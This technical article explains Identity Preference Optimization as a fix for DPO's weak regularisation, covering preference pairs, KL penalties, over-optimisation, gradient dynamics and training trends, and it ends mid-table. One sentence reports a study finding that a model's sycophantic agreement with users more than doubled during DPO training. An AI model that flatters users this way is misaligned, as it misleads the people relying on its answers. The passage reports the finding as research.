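# Identity Preference Optimization (IPO): regularisation and overfitting in training on pairwise feedback

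## Background: training a language model on pairwise comparisons

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* as a correction to the more widely used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO includes a term meant to keep the trained model close to the model it started from. Azar and colleagues argued that DPO can fit the training pairs so closely that this term stops having any effect, and they designed IPO to keep the term effective.

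### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. OpenAI's *direct preference optimization* guide gives the example of a user who asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred response describes morning clouds, later sunshine and a high near 20°C. The rejected response says only that it is not particularly cold. Neither response is wrong, and the label does not record how much better the preferred one is. Developers use such data because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

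*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors labelled the data. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had found a similar average, with rates from about 65% to about 85% depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the comparison. In that study, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Some of the disagreement is therefore random error that averaging removes, but much of it remains, and at least part of that is probably real difference in taste.

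Azar and colleagues define the preference probability p(y ≻ y′ | x) as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The dataset does not contain this probability, only labels that each record one person's choice. If 80% of people prefer y, one label in five will favour y′ on average, and a label that favours y will look the same as it would if 99% of people preferred y. The same two long responses are seldom compared twice, so the observed frequency for a pair is nearly always 0 or 1, whatever the true probability.

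Many labels no longer come from people. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, says in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text) that most DPO training now uses labels from a strong language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes one such dataset. Twenty-four models wrote responses, and a judge model scored each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team then paired the best-scoring response to each prompt with the worst, which gave 245,898 pairs. The Olmo 3 team used no judge for 125,000 of its pairs. It took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

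A fixed rule of this kind lacks a labeler's randomness, but it can still be biased. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs that compared a large model's response with a small model's led to a higher rate than training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

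### Policies and the distance between them

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. For the model in training, this distribution is called the *policy*, written π(y | x). The *reference policy*, πref, is a frozen copy of the model as it was when training started. The *sampling distribution*, μ, is the distribution from which the compared responses were drawn. It is the same as πref in the simplest set-up, but in the Apertus data it is a mixture of 24 models, most of them quite unlike the one in training.

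The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all responses y, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose only two responses exist, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.64, and if the policy gives B a probability of 0, it is log 2, about 0.69.

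The measure weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so a response that the policy has almost stopped producing adds little to the total. It is also asymmetric. Swapping the policy and the reference in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. With a real model, nobody can sum over every possible text, so practitioners average the log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy, as Lambert explains.

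### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. Developers then fit a *reward model* to the comparisons, and finally train the policy to score well on it.

The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to each response. To connect these numbers to the labels, developers normally assume the Bradley-Terry model:

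p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 1.39 gives 0.80. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)), where yw is the preferred response and yl is the rejected one. The assumption reduces people's preferences to one score per response, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

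In the next stage the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ πref)

where E is the average over the policy's own responses. The regularisation strength τ sets the price of moving away from the reference, and a larger τ keeps the policy closer. (The DPO literature writes β for the same quantity.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

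This objective has an exact solution. Writing the KL term inside the average turns the objective into

−τ · E[log( π(y | x) / (πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)) )]

The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Its values do not add up to one, but dividing by their sum, Z(x), makes them a proper distribution q. The objective then equals −τ · KL(π ‖ q) + τ · log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore q itself:

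π(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

or, in short, π ∝ πref · exp(r/τ). In the two-response example, let A score 1.39 higher than B, the difference that corresponds to 80% of people preferring A. With τ = 1 the optimal policy produces A 80% of the time. With τ = 0.5 the figure is 94%, and with τ = 0.1 the odds on A are about a million to one. With τ = 10 it is 53%, and the policy has barely learned the preference.

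The formula is impractical to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy. This requires running several large models at once and generating text throughout training.

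### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their first step is to solve the closed form for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ · log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + τ · log Z(x)

Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, which one can read off from the policy's own probabilities. The next step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term τ · log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains depends on a single quantity, the *log-ratio gap*:

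h = log[π(yw | x) / π(yl | x)] − log[πref(yw | x) / πref(yl | x)]

The gap h measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. It is zero at the start. If A is the preferred response, the policy that went from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 has a gap of log 9, about 2.2. The Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label is now σ(τh), and the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

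−log σ(τh)

Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−τh). This factor is one half at the start and falls to one tenth when τh reaches 2.2, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly contribute less to the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The factor never reaches zero, though, so no finite value of h minimises the loss on a pair.

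In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences exactly and the reward model has reached its best fit. The case for IPO starts from the fact that a finite set of comparisons, each labelled once, falls far short of these conditions.

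IPO trains the policy to maximise the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of that probability, which have no upper limit. The resulting IPO loss sets a finite target of 1/(2τ) for h on each labelled pair, and it penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it.

### Overfitting, over-optimisation and regularisation

A model trained on comparisons can overfit, which means fitting the chance features of a finite dataset at the expense of the preferences behind it. Accuracy then usually rises on the training pairs and falls on pairs held back from training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, because each response appeared in several closely related pairs.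 Processing all the pairs from a prompt together removed the problem.

Over-optimisation arises because the training target, whether a reward model or a set of labels, is only a proxy for the quality that developers want. As Lambert describes, training the policy against the proxy at first improves true quality and later reduces it, even while the proxy score keeps rising. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* fits a curve to this pattern. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, true reward under reinforcement learning follows d · (a − b · log d), where a and b are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero shows that true reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1, and training that moves the policy beyond that distance reduces it.

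More comparisons of the same kind will reduce overfitting, but they may do little about a bias that the labels share, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The two problems are also harder to separate in DPO than in RLHF, because the policy serves as its own reward model and any accidental pattern it fits directly affects what it writes.

In IPO and DPO, *regularisation* means the pull towards the reference policy, with strength τ. (In machine learning, the word also covers other methods, such as stopping training early.) The pull can help with both problems, because it limits how much a single odd label can change the policy and how far the policy moves into regions where the proxy is unreliable. However, it also holds the policy back from learning real preferences, not just accidents in the data.

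### Preference-pair training in 2026

DPO is no longer a standard part of the strongest models' training. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Open recipes in 2024 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central from 2025, after DeepSeek R1, and in 2026 several developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that almost everyone except Olmo 3 has dropped DPO, and that preferences now enter training through the reward in reinforcement learning.

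Why this happened is less certain. Lambert hypothesizes that DPO mainly fixes small flaws left by fine-tuning on other models' outputs, and that cleaner recipes leave fewer of them to fix. Timbers suspects that fashion was partly responsible, and points out that Nvidia saw large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in one of its Nemotron 3 models. Lambert says that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that the choice among its many variants, including IPO, matters far less than the base model and the data.

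DPO is still common outside the leading laboratories. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of post-training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, puts DPO ahead of reinforcement learning because it teaches things such as output format at much lower cost. Commercial access is shrinking, however. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which includes DPO, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027.

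The Apertus team's results suggest that preference training works better with fresh comparisons than with stored ones. Preference training raised the average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3% to 54.8%, and that of their 70-billion-parameter model from 55.3% to 61.2%. The smaller model used only online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses throughout training and a judge model ranks them. In a separate test on that model, *Apertus 1.5* compares online DPO with DPO on a fixed dataset, the setting for which Azar and colleagues formulated IPO. From the same starting point, online DPO raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, from 80.2 to 86.1, while DPO on the fixed dataset left it at 80.0. For the larger model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle responses, so the team had to train on stored pairs first.

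## Why DPO can ignore its own regularisation

Azar and colleagues showed that on some datasets the optimum of the DPO loss is the same for every value of τ, even though the loss contains both τ and the reference policy and so appears to be regularised. Their argument starts from an objective general enough to cover RLHF, DPO and IPO.

### The ΨPO objective

The general objective, ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation), uses preference probabilities directly instead of reward scores. The policy π maximises

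E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x))] − τ · KL(π ‖ πref)

The average runs over responses y from the policy and opponents y′ from the sampling distribution μ. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It turns the chance of winning a comparison into a payoff. The derivation of the optimal RLHF policy works for any payoff, so the best policy here has the same form:

π(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) · exp(g(y)/τ)

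where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x)) over opponents from μ.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of winning, which corresponds to choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the *logit* of q. The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so the payoff is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents gives r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every y. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so this is equivalent to the RLHF objective. DPO has the same optimum under the same model.

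Log-odds change slowly around 50% and quickly near 100%. Raising a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the payoff. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, almost 18 times as much, though both steps win over one more person in a hundred. Few developers would deliberately choose these priorities, under which going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 and going from 0.30 to 0.70 adds only 1.7.

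The match between DPO and the logit payoff depends on the Bradley-Terry model. When no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, DPO's optimum is the closest fit, where each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from μ, a higher score always goes with a higher win rate against μ. Lopsided wins can widen the gaps between DPO's scores but cannot change the ranking. Azar and colleagues report a conflicting example with four responses, in which DPO chose a response with an average win rate of 50% over one with 69%. They attribute this to the first response beating one opponent 99% of the time. The DPO optimum does not explain that outcome, though sampling or incomplete training might.

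### A preference without exceptions

If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference between their scores, and the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero for every τ. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the predictor that minimises the average logistic loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference probability is 1.

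The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it is bounded and the payoff is not. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, abandoning B altogether costs τ · log 2, or about 0.69τ. Even at τ = 100 the cost is only 69, and an infinite payoff outweighs it. (IPO's payoff never exceeds 1, so its penalty keeps its effect.)

For any preference short of unanimity, the optimal log-ratio gap is finite:

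h = logit(p)/τ

The table shows the probability that the optimal policy gives to A in this two-response case.

| Share of people who prefer A | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 80% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Azar and colleagues describe the regularisation as growing weaker as preferences become more deterministic, but it weakens slowly over most of the range. At τ = 10, one dissenter in a million keeps the policy's probability of choosing the preferred response at 80%, and only complete unanimity removes the effect of τ. Large populations are rarely unanimous, so the result would matter little if developers knew the true preference probabilities.

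### Finite samples

Developers have a sample of labels instead, and a sample is often unanimous when the population is not. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A, and that five people chosen at random compare A with B. If a share p̂ of them choose A, the DPO loss on this pair is

−p̂ · log σ(τh) − (1 − p̂) · log σ(−τh)

The loss is lowest when σ(τh) = p̂, so the best gap is logit(p̂)/τ. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 41%, is that four of the five choose A. The gap is then logit(0.8)/τ, or about 1.39/τ, which is also the correct value for the population. But all five choose A with a probability of 0.8⁵, about 33%. Although only one label has changed, the loss now keeps falling as h grows, and the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of τ.

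The chance that all labels favour A falls as the number of labels grows, to 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. But preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, which makes every pair unanimous. In this example, a fifth of such pairs would have an infinite gap in the wrong direction.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) extends the argument to a whole dataset. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every global optimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, for any positive τ. Changing τ can slow the optimiser's approach to these optima but does not change them. The assumptions are fairly close to practice, since most pairs have one label and the models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

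When responses recur in several pairs, some datasets do have a finite optimum. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best fit gives all three the same score. The optimum is infinite if the responses can be divided into two groups, one of which won every comparison with the other. Azar and colleagues tested such a case with three responses, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO converged to producing only A at every τ they tried.

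Another simulation used 1,000 responses that people like equally and 1,000 randomly sampled comparisons. The right policy was the uniform one, which was also the reference. Most responses appeared in only a few comparisons, so some had only wins and others only losses. DPO concentrated nearly all the probability on a few of the winners, and raising τ barely helped. In a smaller version with 100 responses, DPO did approach the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, which is what overfitting would predict.

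### The underfitted reward model

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so its ideal reward difference on a unanimous pair is also infinite. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model or stop training it early, which leaves it underfitted, with finite scores. The KL penalty in the next stage then works as intended. If the fitted difference between A and B is 3 and τ is 10, the optimal gap is 0.3 and the policy produces A 57% of the time. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

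Another result in the same paper narrows this explanation. If some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. This condition excludes the problematic datasets, where the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to infinity. On these datasets neither method has a finite optimum, and RLHF gives a sensible policy only because the reward model's training stops early. DPO training could stop early too. If it ends when τh reaches 3, the gap is 0.3 at τ = 10, the same as for the RLHF policy.

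RLHF's advantage therefore comes from how people train reward models, not from the objective itself. That training does not guarantee underfitting, since InstructGPT's reward model overfit early.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* tests this more directly by putting an explicit reward model back into DPO. The team fitted a reward model to the preference pairs, then trained the policy so that τh matched the reward model's score difference on each pair. These differences are always finite, which gives the policy a finite target. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, the resulting model beat the starting model 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for ordinary DPO. The benefit was clearer on summarisation data that the team had skewed towards short summaries, where the method significantly outperformed DPO. The small difference on the unskewed data suggests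 that DPO's infinite optimum did limited harm there. In the summarisation experiments, the team used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, which would have protected DPO from the worst effects of long training.

### How far training gets

The argument so far proves that, with a flexible enough policy and one label per pair, the DPO loss has no finite minimum and τ does not affect which policy minimising it leads towards. It does not show how large the gaps become in a network trained for a few passes over the data, or whether gaps of that size make the network's responses worse.

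DPO's updates weaken as the gap grows. Under plain gradient descent, which changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss, the gap on a single pair follows, in continuous time t,

dh/dt = τ/(1 + exp(τh))

and, starting from h = 0, the solution satisfies

τh + exp(τh) = 1 + τ²t

The exponential soon dominates, so the gap h is approximately log(τ²t)/τ. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives this logarithmic law for DPO. The optimal gap is infinite, but training moves towards it very slowly, because each further increase of 2.3/τ takes ten times as much training as the one before.

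The law is a case of an older result about classifiers. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on data that a linear rule can label without error. Under gradient descent, the logistic loss falls roughly as 1/t, while the weights grow without limit, as log t. This growth is mostly harmless in a classifier, because the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights. The size of h matters much more in DPO, because it determines how often the policy produces each response.

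Stopping early restores much of τ's influence. At t = 1,000, the formula gives a gap of 6.9 for τ = 1, 1.15 for τ = 10 and 0.16 for τ = 100. With a 50–50 reference, the policy would produce the preferred response 99.9%, 76% and 54% of the time, respectively. A developer comparing the trained models would conclude that the regularisation was working, even though the optimum is the same for all three values of τ.

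Real models show this pattern over at least part of the range. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with several values of τ and estimated the KL divergence from 32 sampled responses per prompt. Larger values led to smaller divergences. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that the relationship reverses at very small values. τ also multiplies the gradient, so a tiny τ weakens the updates as well as the regularisation. Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops when the slope falls below some tolerance δ. The final gap is then

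h = log(τ/δ − 1)/τ, for τ > 2δ

This gap is largest when τ is about 4.6δ. When τ is below 2δ, the policy hardly moves. In Kruzhilov's runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain stochastic gradient descent, the policy stayed close to the reference at τ = 0.0005, while the divergence per token was 0.83 at τ = 0.002 and 0.54 at τ = 0.01.

Early stopping is an imprecise form of regularisation because it ends training on every pair at the same point. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* finds that, in a simplified model where a response's probability depends only on its word counts, training degenerates sooner on pairs of similar responses. Stopping early enough to prevent this can leave pairs of less similar responses undertrained.

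The logarithmic law also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's update by a measure of its recent gradients, so steps can stay large while the gradients shrink. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that on linearly separable data Adam can reduce the logistic loss far faster than 1/t, so the gaps grow faster than log t. Their proof leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor for stability. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) finds that with this constant, Adam's updates eventually resemble those of gradient descent. Azar and colleagues used 18,000 steps of Adam in their three-response experiment, which probably brought DPO much closer to its limit than plain gradient descent would have.

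Gaps in language models can grow much faster than the single-pair formula predicts. In their main run with τ = 0.1, Xu and colleagues measured a DPO gap of 1,540 after 2,000 steps. At that point τh is 154 and the pair's own gradient has shrunk by a factor of about 10⁶⁷, so it cannot have driven the growth. Large individual steps, Adam's rescaling and updates from other pairs are more likely causes. In six other models, the gap reached between 204 and 629. Xu and colleagues therefore defend only the qualitative prediction that the gap grows without limit, and do not claim that the formula gives the rate under Adam.

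Conflicting labels can limit the gaps even when each pair has only one label. When Xu and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in one dataset, the final DPO gap fell from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64 respectively. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the predicted gap is logit(1 − ε)/τ, the same formula as for five people comparing one pair. With a single scale factor fitted to the run without flipped labels, the formula gives about 130, 97 and 61. This is probably because a network treats similar pairs alike, so contradictory labels on different pairs act like a split vote on one pair.

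Human labels contain many such contradictions, which may keep DPO's gaps finite until the network has trained long enough to memorise individual labels. Labels assigned by a fixed rule limit the gaps less. For example, on the Olmo 3 pairs that compare a large model's response with a small one's, a network that can tell the two models apart can fit every label. The gaps then depend mainly on the learning rate and how long the developer trains.

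## How IPO sets a finite target for each pair

Any payoff function Ψ with an upper limit would keep the KL penalty effective. Azar and colleagues use the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name.

### The win-rate objective

When Ψ is the identity, the policy maximises

E[p(y ≻ μ | x)] − τ · KL(π ‖ πref)

The average is over responses y drawn from the policy. The term p(y ≻ μ | x) is the win rate of y against the sampling distribution μ, which is the average probability that a person prefers y to a response drawn from μ. Raising a preference probability from 0.98 to 0.99 now counts as a gain of 0.01, the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. The objective also doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it still makes sense when preferences form a cycle. In the four-response example where DPO chose a response with a 50% win rate, IPO chose the one with a 69% win rate.

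This is the RLHF objective with a win rate in place of the reward, so its solution has the same form:

π*(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) · exp(p(y ≻ μ | x)/τ)

Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and e^(1/τ). The optimal policy therefore never raises or lowers a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). That factor is 1.1 at τ = 10, 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A small τ makes the regularisation very weak, but the limit for a given τ holds whatever the preference data are.

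The KL divergence is also bounded. The penalty, τ times the divergence, is zero if the policy stays at the reference, so at the optimum it cannot exceed the gain in win rate. If μ is the reference policy, the win rate starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. The divergence is then at most 1/(2τ), or 0.05 at τ = 10.

A developer could optimise this objective by reinforcement learning, with an estimated win rate as the reward. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both estimating the win rate and running reinforcement learning, so they looked for a loss that works directly on labelled pairs, as DPO's does.

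### From the optimal policy to a squared loss

For any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[πref(y)/πref(y′)]

This is the log-ratio gap again, except that either response may come first. Dividing the closed form for y by the closed form for y′ cancels the normalising sum and leaves

h*(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so at the optimum no two responses' log-odds have shifted by more than 1/τ.

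There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and the optimal policy satisfies all of them at once. To find it by gradient descent, Azar and colleagues square the error in each equation and average over pairs drawn independently from μ:

L(π) = E[(h(y, y′) − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ)²]

The optimal policy brings this loss to zero, the lowest value a sum of squares can take. Unlike IPO, DPO puts the gap into the Bradley-Terry model.

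Azar and colleagues prove that L has no other minimum, local or global, as long as μ, πref and the policy all give positive probability to the same set of responses. The proof writes the policy as a softmax, in which each response has a score s(y) and a probability proportional to exp(s(y)). This makes the gap h linear in the scores and the loss quadratic. A quadratic that is never negative is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The only change to the scores that preserves every gap is adding the same constant to all of them, which doesn't change the policy.

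Without the condition about the set of responses, more than one policy can minimise the loss. In a counterexample from the same paper, the reference is uniform over three responses, but μ only ever produces the first two. The loss then fixes only the ratio of π(y1) to π(y2). Suppose everyone prefers y1 to y2 and τ = 1, so the ratio should be e^0.5, about 1.65. A policy with probabilities 0.415, 0.252 and 0.333 minimises the loss, but so does one that produces the third response 99% of the time and the other two in the same ratio as before. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) meets the condition by assuming that the compared responses come from the reference policy. A finite dataset cannot meet it, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every text and the dataset contains very few of them.

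The theorem also assumes that each response's score can vary freely. In a neural network, one set of parameters determines all the scores, so the loss may not be convex in those parameters.

### Single labels in place of win rates

The squared loss still contains win rates, which nobody knows. Azar and colleagues replace their difference with a single label I(y, y′), equal to 1 if the person preferred y and 0 if the person preferred y′:

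E[(h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ)²]

The two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same minimum, even though the label looks like the wrong target for an individual pair. The label is never negative, whereas the difference in win rates is negative whenever y is the weaker response. If people always prefer y, the label is always 1, even when the two win rates are close.

To see why, write w(y) for the win rate p(y ≻ μ) and u(y) for log[π(y)/πref(y)], so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). Expanding the squares gives the same h² term in both losses, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy. It remains to show that the cross-terms match:

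E[h · I] = E[h · (w(y) − w(y′))]

On the left, u(y) multiplies the label. Averaging the label over all opponents y′ gives the win rate of y, so this part is E[u(y) · w(y)]. The label also multiplies −u(y′), and averaging it over all y gives the probability that y′ loses, 1 − w(y′). Since y and y′ come from the same distribution, the two parts combine to

E[u(y) · (2w(y) − 1)]

Expanding the right side gives 2E[u(y) · w(y)] − 2E[u(y)] · E[w(y)], because y and y′ are independent. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate under μ is one half, and the right side equals the left.

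A label can thus be a poor target for its own pair and still be correct on average over all the responses that a given response is compared with. The argument requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Datasets that pair the best response with the worst, or a large model's response with a small model's, do not meet this condition.

The identity function has an advantage when each pair has only one label. With any other bounded Ψ, a single label gives either Ψ(1) or Ψ(0), and the expected value is linear in the preference probability. A curved Ψ would therefore act as a rescaled identity.

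The last step uses each recorded comparison twice. A pair in which yw beat yl supplies the ordering (yw, yl) with label 1 and the ordering (yl, yw) with label 0. Reversing the order changes the sign of h, which the square removes. The average of the two terms is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

One ordering aims for a gap of 1/τ and the other for a gap of 0, so the combined target is halfway between. Using both orderings also reduces the variance of the estimated loss. Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

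(h − 1/(2τ))²

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, restate the result for a finite set of responses. They weight each squared term by how often μ produces the pair and how often people choose its first member. If μ gives every response a positive probability, the closed-form policy is the only one that minimises the weighted sum. With unlimited comparisons drawn from such a μ, training on labels therefore gives the same policy as training on win rates.

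### The algorithm and its gradient

Training proceeds as in DPO, starting from the reference policy, and only the formula applied to h differs. For each batch of pairs, the developer computes the gaps, averages (h − 1/(2τ))² and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce it. The cost is therefore the same. The gradient of the IPO loss on one pair is

2(h − 1/(2τ)) · ∇[log π(yw | x) − log π(yl | x)]

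and that of the DPO loss is

−τσ(−τh) · ∇[log π(yw | x) − log π(yl | x)]

The two gradients are multiples of the same vector and differ only in their coefficients. A training step moves against the gradient, so IPO pushes the gap h upwards with strength 1/τ − 2h, and DPO with strength τσ(−τh). The table gives both strengths for τ = 0.1, where IPO's target is 5.

| Gap h | IPO push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|
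| 0 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 7.5 | −5 | 0.032 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.027 |

The gradient of IPO's loss with respect to h changes sign at the target, as the gradients written out in *3D-Properties* (2024) also show. Beyond the target, a training step makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one. DPO's gradient shrinks steadily as h grows but never changes sign. At IPO's target, τh = 1/2, DPO's gradient is still 76% of its initial size for any τ.

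Multiplying the IPO loss by τ and dropping constants gives τh² − h. The −h term rewards a larger gap at a fixed rate, and the τh² term penalises the square of the gap. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit this quadratic term with keeping the policy's log-ratios close to those of the reference.

A smaller τ makes the first gradients larger in IPO but smaller in DPO. At h = 0, the gradient with respect to h has magnitude 1/τ in IPO, as Kruzhilov points out, and τ/2 in DPO. Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the first IPO gradients ten times larger and the first DPO gradients ten times smaller. The version of the paper that Azar and colleagues published in 2024 multiplies the loss by τ, but the 2023 preprint does not. This factor makes the initial gradient magnitude 1 for every τ without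 moving the minimum. Adam largely cancels such constant factors, so they matter more under plain gradient descent.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, warn that IPO's gradients may become large enough to destabilise training, because of the size of 1/(2τ) and the reference policy's own log-ratio between the two responses. The reference's log-ratio cancels at the start, when the policy is still a copy of the reference, so the early risk comes from a small τ. Later, the gradient with respect to a pair's gap is proportional to the gap's distance from the target, whereas in DPO it never exceeds τ.

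On a single pair, plain gradient descent gives dh/dt = 1/τ − 2h in continuous time. Starting from h = 0, the solution is

h = (1 − e^(−2t))/(2τ)

Under IPO, the remaining distance to the target halves at regular intervals, whereas DPO's gap keeps growing logarithmically with time. Xu and colleagues give a rate of 2τ² where this formula has 2, which corresponds to multiplying the loss by τ². With that scaling, dividing τ by ten makes convergence a hundred times slower.

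Xu and colleagues also measured where the gap ended up after 1,000 training steps with five values of τ:

| τ | Target 1/(2τ) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.9 |
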